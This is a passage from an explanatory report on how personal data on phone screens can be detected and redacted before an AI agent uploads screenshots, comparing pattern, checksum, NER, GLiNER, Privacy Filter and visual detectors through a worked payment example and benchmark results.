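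When someone's screen content became more negative than usual for them, they tended to report more depressive symptoms at the next survey. But people who generally saw more negative content than others were not more depressed, so a recipient couldn't diagnose a stranger from the general mood of a few screens. A recipient with a long record of one person might notice a change, although the average effect was small and varied widely between people. An agent also uploads far fewer images than this study collected, and only while working on a task.

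Predicting behavior is difficult too. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained models on 1.9 million screenshots from a month of phone use by 20 people to predict what each would do next. A judge model rated 17.1% of the predictions as good matches for what the person did, and 26% when the predicting model was highly confident. This is well above chance, because an open-ended prediction has thousands of possible answers, but it is much less reliable than reading a name from a contact list.

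### What the wording gives away

Text can identify people even when it contains no names. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a model to infer each user's details from the rest. The model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Most of the evidence for country and gender appeared in the first 5% of a user's history.

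The errors followed stereotypes. The model misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A wrong profile can still harm someone if a company acts on it. The profiles came from chat histories rather than screens, but an agent's screenshots often include the user's own messages and notes.

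The strongest current models can sometimes identify who wrote an unsigned text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Success depends on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown to it. Tom is probably safe, because his message is one line long and he may have published nothing. The risk is greater for a well-known blogger who drafts an anonymous post while an agent is running.

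### What a recipient learns from the payment to Dana

The table covers the whole payment task and separates what a recipient reads from what it might infer.

| Source | Reads directly | Might infer | How reliable the inference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user is paying Dana Whitfield 48.20 for dinner | They know each other and probably ate together | High |
| Dana's details | Her name, phone number, address and face | Her approximate age and income | Low for income, the most common error in Priva-See |
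| Card | The full number | The card network and the issuing bank, from the opening digits | Very high |
| Tom's message | Tom's clinic appointment is now on Thursday | Tom is having medical treatment | Moderate, and a model could mistake the user for the patient |
| Home screen | The names of the installed apps | The user's interests, bank, religion or sexual orientation | Depends on the app |
| Recent contacts | The names of people the user pays | Friends, relatives or a landlord | Low from one screen, higher if the same payments recur |

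Most of the direct identifiers on the payment screen belong to Dana, but Cen and colleagues scored only the phone owner's profile. So their results don't show how often a model would accurately profile someone in Dana's position, or how often it would attach her address to the user. Such mistakes wouldn't protect her, because her name, phone number and address appear together on the screen and a recipient can copy them without inferring anything.

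Each new task adds to what the provider can link to the user's account. If the user paid Dana every Friday, the screenshots would show a regular dinner companion. Repeated mentions of the clinic in Tom's messages would suggest a long course of treatment, even if no single message named an illness.

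## Choose how to detect personal data on a screen

A scrubbing layer can remove only what its detector finds. Detectors differ mainly in the input they need. Patterns, word lists and most trained models work on text, while visual detectors work on the image. Most working systems combine several methods.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a pattern, usually written as a regular expression (regex), that describes the shape of a value. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, a credit card number has 12 to 19 digits. A program can check a whole screen of text against such a pattern almost instantly. But order numbers, tracking numbers and booking references are often long strings of digits too, so the pattern can match them by mistake.

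Card numbers have a built-in defence against this confusion. The issuer chooses the last digit so that a certain sum over all the digits is divisible by 10. The steps of this test, the Luhn formula, appear in the PCI Security Standards Council's *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), a note from the card industry's standards body:

1. Start with the second digit from the right and double every other digit. If a result is greater than 9, subtract 9.
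2. Add up these results and the digits that were skipped.
3. If the total is divisible by 10, the number passes.

The card number on the payment screen is 4111 1111 1111 1111. The Luhn check doubles every second digit, starting here with the 4, which gives one 8 and seven 2s, or 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and add 8. The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

As the council points out, passing the Luhn test shows only that a card number is possible, not that a bank has issued it. For any string of digits, one of the ten possible final digits passes, so about a tenth of random numbers pass. Suppose a shop builds its order numbers from a store code, the date and a serial number. Order 4026 1205 0004 8317 would be from store 40 on 5 December 2026. Its Luhn sum is 50, a multiple of 10, so it passes. It also starts with a 4, as Visa cards do, so a detector would mark it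 as a card. The order before it, ending in 8316, would fail the test.

In a small test published with *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, an add-on for the website software Drupal, a regex alone wrongly marked 21 strings as credit card numbers. Adding the Luhn checksum reduced this to seven.

Some products also skip card numbers that the industry reserves for testing. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes this for Purview, the company's data protection service. The number in the example is a well-known test number, so a developer who tries it in such a product will see no detection and may wrongly conclude that the card rule is broken.

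### Word lists and nearby labels

A dictionary detector looks for exact words. The most useful dictionary on a phone is the user's contact list. Dana Whitfield's name and number are probably in it, so a lookup would find them without a trained model. It would not find the name or number of a taxi driver or seller the user has never saved.

Yuan and Li built this idea into PrivacyGuard as an optional store of the user's own values and aliases. The rest of their detector also works without a trained model, using formats, on-screen labels and 33 word lists that together take up 0.28 megabytes. A trained NER model can take up several gigabytes of memory.

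Labels matter most for numbers. A detector cannot tell what a figure such as 1,204.50 means by itself, but the label "Balance" next to it shows that it is the amount of money in somebody's account. The balance example comes from *Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which describes another protection layer for phone agents. On a screen, the label and the number are usually separate elements, so the detector has to match them by position.

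PrivacyGuard uses a label as evidence for the value beside it but does not mark the label itself. Breaks in the layout stop a label from affecting unrelated text further away. PrivacyGuard treats a number as personal data only if its context, or something seen earlier in the session, gives it a private role. Under such a rule, the 48.20 in the amount field would probably stay visible, and the agent needs it to check the payment.

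### How Presidio combines the methods

Presidio is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, and researchers often use it as a baseline. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes an engine that runs recognisers, each of which detects one or more types of data. Some recognisers are patterns, others are trained models, and developers can add their own. For each match, the engine returns the type, the position in the text and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers can also supply a deny list of words to always mark and an allow list of words to ignore.

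The score depends partly on the surrounding words. In Microsoft's *Example 6*, the pattern for US zip codes starts with a score of 0.01 because five digits are weak evidence. If the word "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, then raises the result from 0.36 to 0.4, the minimum for matches with supporting context. By default, a passed checksum raises the score to 1.0 whatever the surrounding words are, so the shop's order number above would count as a card with full confidence.

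The developer sets a threshold, and Presidio discards matches that score below it. The default is 0, which keeps every match, including five-digit numbers that score 0.01. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes Presidio miss some real personal data. Equalify, a university project that processes course materials, set its threshold at 0.85 and switched off the detection of names, places and dates, because Presidio kept mistaking technical terms, company names and job titles for them. That may suit course materials, but a phone agent that did the same would upload Dana's name from every screen that shows it.

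Presidio's default context feature compares single words only, so it can't use a two-word phrase such as "card holder" as a clue. A program can also pass in context that isn't part of the text, such as the name of a database column. A scrubbing layer could supply a form field's label from the accessibility tree this way.

Microsoft's *Presidio*, the toolkit's home page, warns that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and recommends additional protections.

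### Models that label words

An NER model learns from large amounts of labeled text which words are likely to be names, given the words around them. In its standard English set-up, Presidio uses an NER model from the open-source library spaCy.

OpenAI (2026) released a newer model of this kind, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. Anyone can download it, adapt it and use it commercially. It has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million are active at a time, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It recognises eight types of data: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

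Privacy Filter gives each token a probability for every possible tag. A tag combines a type with a position: the beginning, inside or end of a value, or a value that is a single token. Eight types with four positions make 32 tags, and one more marks ordinary text. If "Dana" and "Whitfield" were each a single token, they should get "beginning of person" and "end of person". A final step chooses the most probable valid sequence of tags, so "end of person" can't follow ordinary text. Developers can adjust this step to mark more text, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

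OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an example of the kind of mistake such a model makes. In an email about a product launch, Privacy Filter correctly masks the names, the email address and the phone number. It also masks the launch date as a private date and the project file number, 4829-1037-5581, as an account number. By OpenAI's definition, a private date has to identify a private person, which a launch date doesn't. The file number has a Luhn sum of 58, and a valid card number's sum is a multiple of 10, so a checksum would have ruled out a payment card. It wouldn't have ruled out a bank account, because many account numbers don't use the Luhn formula.

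### Models that accept any label

Privacy Filter detects eight fixed types of personal data, and changing them requires further training. GLiNER, a small open model, takes the types as part of its input, so a developer who starts with "person name" and "phone number" can add "medical appointment" later without retraining.

Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, describe how it works:

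1. The program puts the labels and the text into one sequence, with markers between them, and the model reads the whole sequence at once.
2. The model turns each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for every run of up to 12 words in the text.
3. It compares each run of words with each label and calculates a score between 0 and 1.
4. The program discards scores of 0.5 or less. It then accepts the highest-scoring run of words, skips any that overlap with it, and moves on to the next highest.

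The model learned from about 45,000 passages that ChatGPT had labeled with some 13,000 different types, which is why it can handle labels that nobody planned for. It did worse than another model on tweets, so it may also do worse on text messages, which are similarly informal. The 12-word limit can be too short for a full postal address with an apartment, city, state and country.

Developers have since adapted GLiNER to detect personal data, and NVIDIA and the company Knowledgator both offer such versions. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a version that detects 42 types, from first names to card security codes and account recovery codes. It was trained on 4,910 synthetic texts in seven European languages. It can mark a first name inside a full name, so a developer can decide how much to hide. It had the highest F1 score of five open detectors, including OpenAI's,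 on a set of legal and medical texts, but tends to mistake ordinary nouns, companies and products for people. This could cause many false alarms on phones, where screens are full of app and brand names.

### Language models as detectors

A general language model can also find personal data if the prompt asks for it. It can follow instructions that would be hard to write as a rule, such as "mark anything about the health of someone other than the user". *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation on 32 benchmarks, included GPT-4o in its comparison of detectors by having it return all the personal data in a text as a list of exact strings.

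A phone agent can't use a hosted model to detect personal data, because it would have to upload the unprotected screen to find out what to remove. The model has to run on the phone, or at least on hardware the user controls, and speed becomes the obstacle, as it was for AutoDroid's small model. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, while GLiNER and Privacy Filter process a text in a single pass.

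If the model returns a list of strings, the program also has to find each one on the screen. If the model returns "5550142" for a number shown as "555-0142", an exact search finds nothing, and the number stays visible unless the program allows for such differences.

Combining methods seems to help. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), a combined detector reached an average F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for a language model alone and 0.36 for NER alone.

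### Detectors that work on the image

All the methods so far depend on OCR to read a screenshot. Zhao, Zou and colleagues measured the processing time of a layer that combines OCR, GLiNER and patterns. OCR took 0.84 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, and the GLiNER model took 0.66 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, using about 2.8 gigabytes of memory. With the remaining steps, the total was 1.77 seconds per image. This would add about 44 seconds to a task with 25 screenshots, and probably more on a phone.

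Zhao (2026), in *WEBPII*, trained an object detector called WebRedact to draw boxes around regions of a web page that may contain sensitive information, without reading the text in them. WebRedact takes about 20 milliseconds per image on a mid-range PC processor, compared with 1.3 seconds for OCR followed by Presidio. It was also more accurate than the text-based methods on Amazon pages, which Zhao had kept out of the training data.

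To train it, Zhao collected screenshots of online shops and had a language model rebuild 408 page layouts as working code. The code filled the pages with invented names, addresses and orders, which gave the program the exact position of every value and let it label the resulting 44,865 images automatically. The labels cover some data that most detectors ignore, such as order numbers, tracking numbers and delivery dates. Zhao cites research in which the merchant and date of four card payments were enough to identify 90% of 1.1 million people.

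WebRedact gives up detail for speed and has only two categories, text and image. The text category includes product descriptions as well as personal data, so a scrubbing layer that covered every box could hide the product the agent is supposed to buy. WebRedact also doesn't identify whether a box contains a name or a phone number, which the layer needs to choose a placeholder such as PHONE_1. The image category includes product photos, so finding Dana's face reliably requires a separate face detector, which phone cameras have had for years.

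### What makes a screen harder than a document

Most text detectors are trained on sentences, and a screen has few of them. OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter depends on surrounding words by giving it invented values with a clue before them, a clue after them or no clue. For example, the phone number 442 222 47571 was tested with and without "This is my home landline number:" in front of it.

| Type of data | Recall with no clue | Clue after the value | Clue before the value |
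|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Address | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| Email address | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |

The @ sign makes an email address easy to recognise without other clues. A phone number in a contact card often stands alone, like Dana's, and the model was weak at detecting such numbers. If the accessibility tree describes an element as a phone field, a scrubbing layer could add the missing clue by putting the word "phone" in front of the value before running the detector.

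Detectors also treat the same word differently depending on its context. Zhao, Zou and colleagues give the example of the name Alice, which a detector may miss in the user's instruction but mark on the screen. The agent then looks for Alice on a screen that no longer shows her name. To avoid this, the researchers leave a word visible for the whole session if the detector treated it as harmless in the instruction. They reason that hiding it later would protect nothing, because the provider has already received it. But if the detector missed the name in "Pay Dana Whitfield 48.20 for dinner", Dana's name would stay readable on every later screen.

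**Markup.** The accessibility tree contains too much text that isn't meant for people. Dana's phone number, for example, comes with the coordinates [216,364][480,404], which a loose digit pattern could also mark as personal data. Zhao, Zou and colleagues exempt tag names and other parts of the markup from their patterns. A developer can avoid most of these false matches by running the detector only on the attributes that hold text, such as the visible text, hints and descriptions.

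Checksums can make a detector miss real numbers when OCR misreads a character. The Luhn formula was designed to catch typing mistakes, so it rejects a card number if any single digit is wrong. If OCR reads the last digit of the card as a 7, the sum becomes 36, which isn't a multiple of 10, and the number fails. The detector then doesn't mark it, and the layer uploads a picture in which the real number is legible. A safer rule would also mark any number that looks like a card number and appears next to a word such as "Visa" or "card", even if the checksum fails.

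Approximate matching helps when the layer has seen the value before. Zhao, Zou and colleagues count the character changes needed to turn one string into the other, divide by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1. They treat the strings as the same value if this similarity is above 0.85. If OCR reads Dana's number, 555-0142, as 555-O142, with a letter O, one of eight characters is wrong. The similarity is 0.875, so the layer still recognises the number. However, 555-0143 is just as similar to Dana's number and could belong to somebody else.

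**Half-typed fields.** A screenshot may show a partly completed form, for example if the agent takes over from the user halfway through. The first eight digits of a card number don't match a card pattern, and "dana.whit" isn't yet an email address. Zhao's training images include such forms, with the first fields complete, one unfinished (such as "New M" for a city) and the rest empty. A visual detector can learn to mark the field itself, regardless of how much of the value has been typed.

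**Several languages.** A phone may show English menus around a message in another language. When the clue came first, Privacy Filter's recall was 95.6% in English but 74.1% in Bengali. In 2023, the English version of GLiNER failed almost completely on Bengali. A multilingual version did much better but was still weak. PrivacyGuard's rules and word lists cover English and Chinese, so supporting another language would require new ones.

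### Joining the pieces of a value

Line breaks are the last difference, and they cause trouble for every text method. OpenAI found that when a LinkedIn address was split over several lines, Privacy Filter didn't recognise it as a web address. It marked "marissa" and "carter-1987" as two people and left the rest unmarked. OCR constantly produces such fragments because it returns a separate box for each piece of text, often out of reading order.

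PrivacyGuard joins the pieces of text before it looks for personal data. It links each piece to the next one to the right at about the same height or, if there is none, to a piece below that starts at the same left edge. It follows links to the right before moving down, as a reader of English would. Large gaps separate unrelated text, and smaller gaps separate fragments within a chunk. PrivacyGuard also records which pixels each character came from.

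For example, OCR may return Dana's address as three boxes: "350 5th", then "Avenue," to its right, and "Apt. 24B" on the line below. A detector that checked each box separately might find nothing or mark "5th" as a date. Joining the text gives the detector "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B", which looks much more like an address. If the detector flags it, the links from the text to the boxes show which three areas of the image to cover.

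Joining creates more text to interpret, so different rules may match the same characters. PrivacyGuard collects all the candidate matches before accepting any. It first checks whether one lies inside another, whether their types conflict, and how strong the evidence is for each. If these checks don't decide between them, it compares their type priorities, scores and evidence sources. PrivacyGuard can still keep the part of a rejected candidate that doesn't overlap with the accepted one, if that part passes a new check.

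Suppose a name rule matches "Dana Whitfield 555" and a phone rule matches "555-0142". If the phone match has stronger evidence, the program removes "555" from the name match and checks "Dana Whitfield" again as a name. If it discarded the whole name match instead, it would upload Dana's name.

Yuan and Li tested PrivacyGuard with each step switched off in turn. Without the step that settles competing claims, it found 33.2% of English addresses in full, down from 89.8%. On a set of app screenshots, removing the joining step reduced the share of values found in full from 86.0% to 72.2% and precision from 91.2% to 67.6%. Joining therefore prevents false alarms as well as misses, perhaps because a fragment on its own is easy to mistake for something else.

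### The payment screen in a simple detector

The table is an invented example of what a basic combination of patterns and NER might do with the payment screen. The detector has a card pattern with a Luhn check, a phone pattern that expects an area code, and an NER model for names, places and dates. It gets its text from OCR and doesn't join fragments. The last row comes from the receipt that follows the payment.

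| On the screen | What the detector marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitfield | The whole name, through NER | Hit |
| 555-0142 | Nothing, because there is no area code | Miss |
| 350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B | "5th Avenue", as a place | Partial hit, the house and apartment numbers remain |
| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | The whole number, through the pattern and checksum | Hit |
| Dana's photo | Nothing, because it contains no text | Miss |
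| Tom's message about the clinic | "Tom" as a name and "Thursday" as a date | Partial hit, the clinic appointment remains |
| The Pay button | "Pay", as a surname | False alarm |
| Payment reference 4026 1205 0004 8317 | The whole number, as a card | False alarm |

The detector completely hides only two of the six items of personal data, and it also hides the button that the agent has to press. The false alarm on the receipt does less harm, because the agent rarely needs a payment reference and the reference can help to identify someone.

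Most of these errors have simple fixes. Looking up values in the contact list would catch the phone number, and perhaps the address if the user has saved it. Joining the OCR fragments would help with the address too, and a face detector would find the photo. An allow list of common button words would keep "Pay" visible. Exempting every button instead would expose Dana's name, phone number and address, which are all inside a button in the condensed text of the payment screen.

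Tom's message is harder to handle because even a perfect detector of names and dates would leave the sentence about a clinic appointment readable. A developer could add a label such as "medical appointment" when using GLiNER, or give a language model on the phone a broader instruction. Either method could still miss a message that says only that the results are back.

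## Check how often the detector fails

Researchers count a detector's failures in several ways, and the same detector can look excellent or poor depending on the method. In the payment example, the invented detector marked "5th Avenue" but left the house and apartment numbers readable. A tester has to decide whether to count that as a hit or a miss.

### Hiding most of an address

Many testers count a piece of personal data as found once the detector has covered most of it. Yuan and Li also report two stricter measures for PrivacyGuard. Complete coverage is the share of pieces that the detector hides in full, and the leaked-character rate is the share of personal-data characters left visible.

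Suppose a delivery screen shows Dana's name (14 characters with the space), her phone number (8) and her full address, "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York, NY" (38). The detector hides the name, the number and all of the address except "350 5th". It has covered 82% of the address, so a tester who counts a value as detected when at least 80% of it is covered would report a recall of 100%. Only two of the three values are completely hidden, so complete coverage is 67%. The leaked-character rate is 7 out of 60, or 12%. Many people could find the building from those seven characters, because 350 5th Avenue is the Empire State Building.

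Yuan and Li compared PrivacyGuard with the earlier protection layer by Zhao, Zou and colleagues, which they call AbI, and found the same gap in AbI. On English text, AbI hid at least 80% of the characters in 82% of the values, but it hid only 55% of the values completely. PrivacyGuard scored about 97% to 98% on both measures.

Complete coverage can also exaggerate a detector's failures. AbI completely hid only 15% of English names, yet it leaked less than 9% of their characters, or about one character per incompletely hidden name. That character may just be the space between "Dana" and "Whitfield", if the detector marks the two words separately. But AbI leaked 52% of the characters in addresses, which is too many for harmless gaps to explain.

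### Head-to-head tests on app screens

The best direct comparison of detectors for phone agents comes from tests that Yuan and Li published with PrivacyGuard in October 2026. One test uses PrivScreen, a set of 500 app screenshots that other researchers assembled. Yuan and Li gave every detector the same OCR output, so the differences come from the detection itself. They also tested English and Chinese chat screens they had made themselves.

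| Detector | Complete coverage, PrivScreen | Precision, PrivScreen | Complete coverage, English chats | Complete coverage, Chinese chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 42% | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| Presidio with GLiNER | 67% | 48% | 55% | 37% |
| AbI | 67% | 66% | 55% | 37% |
| PrivacyGuard | 86% | 91% | 91% | 92% |

GLiNER and AbI both score 67% on PrivScreen, but GLiNER leaked 47% of the sensitive characters and AbI 16%, so GLiNER must have missed many long values altogether. A vision model recovered 92% of the email addresses from the screenshots covered using GLiNER. In the text-only test, the same set-up hid 99% of English email addresses, so a good result on sentences can be a very poor predictor of performance on screens.

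Yuan and Li built both PrivacyGuard and the chat screens, so those two columns deserve less trust. Someone who writes both the rules and the test material knows what the values will look like. They checked that their word lists contained none of the full names or identification numbers from the tests. That rules out simple copying, but a familiar way of writing an address could still help PrivacyGuard. It leads its best competitor by 35 percentage points on the English chat screens and by 19 on PrivScreen.

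The shared OCR engine seems to be PrivacyGuard's default, and PrivacyGuard did best with it among the four engines tested, though it scored between 81% and 86% with all of them. AbI did slightly better with a larger engine (70%) than with the shared one, and much worse with Tesseract, a widely used free engine (33%). If each detector uses its best engine, PrivacyGuard still has a large lead on PrivScreen, about 16 points. A developer who changes the OCR engine after testing should test again.

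On English text, Presidio with additional rules did better than PrivacyGuard on some types of data. It hid every membership number, while PrivacyGuard hid 85%, and it also hid a larger share of account numbers.

### Addresses and Chinese names

Most detectors fail on addresses. The English text test contained 625 addresses, and none of the four competing set-ups completely hid any of them, while PrivacyGuard hid 92%. Of the 668 Chinese addresses, the best competitor hid 3% and PrivacyGuard hid all of them.

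Yuan and Li ran a separate test with 7,800 variants of addresses, including abbreviations, reordered parts and OCR errors. The competitors did better on this test. Presidio with GLiNER completely hid 62% of the English variants and 66% of the Chinese ones. Many variants contain only part of an address, such as the city or the street, and a short piece is probably easier to hide completely.

The other large gap is in names. Presidio with GLiNER completely hid 99.7% of names in English text but only 15% in Chinese text. Presidio alone fell from 96% to 47%. PrivacyGuard, whose word lists include Chinese surnames, hid all 1,183 Chinese names, though the names were invented and their regularity probably helped. Checking the phone's menu language doesn't solve this problem, because an English-speaking user may have contacts whose names appear in Chinese characters. Those contacts would get much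 weaker protection than Dana. Looking up names in the contact list would help protect them.

### Noticing private content and locating it

A vision-language model can look for private content directly in the picture. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent tasks on Android and on Linux PCs. Ten people marked the private regions. Each model had to decide whether a screenshot contained anything private, then locate and label each private element.

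| Average of the eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the screenshot holds private content | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Finds the right element | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Also labels its risk, type and relevance to the task correctly | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The 89% is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark counts even the current time as low-risk private information. Most phone screens may therefore contain something private, in which case a model that always answered yes would score well. The second row is the relevant one for a scrubbing layer, which also needs to know which pixels to cover.

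In the second row, a model's box counts only if the area it shares with the correct box is at least 60% of the area the two cover together. In the payment screen's accessibility tree, the line with Dana's name is 56 pixels high. A box of the right size that is 14 pixels too low just passes, and one that is 15 pixels too low fails. Text on a PC screen is usually smaller, so the same rule allows less error there, which may explain part of the drop to 13.5%.

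The text check is loose. A model that returns only "Dana" passes the check for "Dana Whitfield", because every character it returned appears in the full name. The 52.9% therefore does not measure complete coverage.

Wang and colleagues didn't report ordinary precision because the annotators may have overlooked minor private details, and a model that found them would then be marked wrong. People found the task hard too. On a sample that all ten annotators marked, their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the tested models, wrote the first draft of the annotations that people then corrected, which may have helped its score.

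All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But a phone agent's detector can't rely on a hosted model, so newer models help here only if they can run on the phone.

### Is WebRedact's lead fair?

WebRedact, which draws boxes on web pages without reading the text, seems to perform far better than the text methods. Zhao reports a mean average precision of 0.753 for it on Amazon pages, against 0.183 for OCR followed by Presidio. This score has a maximum of 1 and summarises how precise a detector remains as it marks more of the targets, averaged over the types of target. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as in Wang and colleagues' test.

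The comparison favors WebRedact. Its 0.753 score averages its results on text and on images, and it scored 0.855 on images, which OCR can't read. The 0.753 also includes empty and half-filled forms, while the text methods ran only on completed pages. On completed pages, WebRedact scored 0.663 overall and 0.471 on text alone.

The scoring also penalized the text methods for drawing small boxes. OCR returns one box per word, but the correct answer is a single box around the whole field. If Presidio marked every word of Dana's address separately, the address would be fully hidden, but probably none of the boxes would overlap the field by half. The test would then record one miss and several false alarms. Presidio's recall of 26% and precision of 42% on these pages therefore probably understate the protection it gives.

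The detection targets also seem to have differed. For another text method, Zhao told GPT-4o-mini to mark prices, quantities and product names along with names and addresses. If Presidio was scored on the same categories, it lost points for ignoring prices, even though a detector of personal data should ignore them.

The most comparable figures are 0.471 for WebRedact, 0.183 for Presidio and 0.357 for the best text method, which combines a model that uses page layout with GPT-4o-mini. But WebRedact's text category mixes personal data with product details, so 0.471 doesn't measure how well it finds personal data. Examples of its mistakes may be more useful to a developer. It missed a recipient's first name in large bold type at the top of a page and a delivery date in green, and it wrongly marked an advertising line about saving 15%. On real shop screenshots, which Zhao checked by eye, it was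 unreliable on shipping dates and on cardholder names printed on pictures of cards.

### Tests on ordinary text

There is much more evidence about detectors on plain text, and some of the scores are very low. In *PIIBench*, Jha (2026) combined ten public datasets and ran eight detectors on a sample of 3,383 labeled items. The best detector, Presidio, had an F1 score of 0.1385.

That result is a poor guide to how much personal data leaks. About a quarter of the items (873) are accounting tags from company filings, such as revenue and total assets, which aren't personal data. A detector also had to match each item's exact boundaries and type. Jha had merged more than 80 labels from the original datasets, and the merged "person" type includes gender, age, height and eye color, so a detector that marks only names would miss those other items.

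Two results suggest a mismatch in the scoring. Presidio's F1 score for email addresses was 0.13, although they are among the easiest things to find with a pattern, and a model trained on one of the ten datasets scored only 0.05 overall. Presidio also found none of the 23 credit card items, possibly because invented card numbers often fail the Luhn check it applies.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an evaluation on 32 benchmarks, reports more believable scores. OpenAI's model, Privacy Filter, reached an F1 score of 0.86 on AI4Privacy, a large synthetic dataset, where Presidio scored 0.43 and GLiNER 0.58. On invented medical texts it fell to 0.46, behind GPT-4o at 0.70. Its average score over five datasets was highest for email addresses (0.78) and phone numbers (0.76) and lowest for addresses (0.49) and people's names (0.40). Protecting Dana's payment screen depends heavily on detecting names and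 addresses.

Synthetic data may also make detectors look better than they are, because it can be less varied than the messages people write. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, points out that AI4Privacy generates its texts from templates, which limits their variety.

Privacy Filter's results vary by language in ways that are hard to predict. On customer-support messages, it did as well in French, German and Spanish as in English, with F1 scores around 0.6. On names in general text, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.05 in Italian, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Low scores are partly expected because many names in such text probably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter isn't meant to mark, but this doesn't explain why Italian did so much worse than English.

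Gaps in the training data are the more likely cause of the model's weaker result in Persian. The way the model splits words into tokens was also suspected, because a name in many fragments is harder to recognise, but Hindi words break into more tokens than Persian ones, and the model did much better in Hindi (0.27). In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, an NER model found only 19.5% of the personal data in Polish texts, and a combined detector found 58%.

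A small amount of training may improve a detector in a particular language. In the 32-benchmark evaluation, a multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 100 labeled examples in French, German or Spanish, or about 500 in English. The scoring may explain part of this result, because it accepted any overlap with the labeled text from the multilingual model but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter.

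### From one value to a whole task

A detector with 95% recall can still leak personal data in many tasks, because a single task may contain many values. Suppose a task shows eight different pieces of personal data, close to the average of nine per sample in Cen and colleagues' benchmark. If the detector hides each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it hides all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. It would therefore leak at least one piece in roughly a third of such tasks.

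| Chance of hiding each value | Chance of hiding all eight |
|---|---|
| 42% (Presidio on PrivScreen) | 0.1% |
| 67% (AbI on PrivScreen) | 4% |
| 86% (PrivacyGuard on PrivScreen) | 30% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The detector would have to catch each value 99.4% of the time to hide all personal data in 95% of tasks. No detector in the PrivScreen test comes close.

However, failures are rarely independent. A blurred screenshot or an unfamiliar language can make a detector miss several values at once. If the detector misses either all eight values in a task or none, it hides everything in 95% of tasks and nothing in the other 5%. If it never misses more than one value in a task, something leaks in 40% of tasks. The chance that nothing leaks in a task is therefore between 60% and 95%, even though the detector misses an average of 0.4 values per task in every case.

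Dependence can also concentrate the leaks on particular people. Suppose 90% of tasks are in English, where the detector catches 99% of values, and 10% are in a language where it catches 59%. Average recall is still 95%, and the detector hides all eight values in 83% of tasks. But it does so in 92% of the English tasks and under 2% of the others. Someone who uses the phone in the second language would leak data in almost every task, and the average recall would not show this.

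The failure rate also depends on the type of data. In the English text test, Presidio with GLiNER hid every phone number and bank card and nearly every name, but no complete address. Its chance of hiding all four on a screen like the payment to Dana would therefore be close to zero. With PrivacyGuard's rates for the four types, the chance is about 91%. Neither figure includes Dana's photo.

Values also reappear from screen to screen. A detector that processes identical text ten times will usually make the same decision each time, so the repetition adds no risk. Small changes in layout or OCR output, however, can cause it to miss a value it caught before. If its errors were independent between screens, a detector with 95% recall would hide a phone number on all ten screens only about 60% of the time. A layer that stores each detected value can look for it on later screens, but it can't undo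 the upload of a value that was missed on the first one.

A developer's own test has to be large enough to detect rare misses. As a rule of thumb, a detector that misses none of n independent test values could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 values is consistent with a miss rate of 3%, which would leave all eight values hidden in only 78% of tasks. Supporting a detection rate of 99.4% takes about 500 values without a miss, drawn from many different screens, for each type and language that matters.

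### What false alarms cost

A developer could raise recall by marking almost everything as personal data, but the agent would have little left to work with. A false mark may cover the Pay button, the amount or the only label that distinguishes two similar fields. The agent may then stop, guess or open extra screens, each of which is also uploaded. People also stop using protection that gets in their way, as Equalify's team did with name detection.

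On PrivScreen, Presidio changed an average of 4.6 regions in each screenshot it altered, with a precision of 48%. That suggests two or three unnecessary covers per altered screenshot, although a few may hide private details that the benchmark doesn't count. PrivacyGuard changed an average of 2.3 regions with a precision of 91%, or about one unnecessary cover in every five altered screenshots. Privacy Filter has a similar weakness on text. On most of the datasets, it found 70% to 85% of the personal data, but only 31% to 54% of what it marked was correct.

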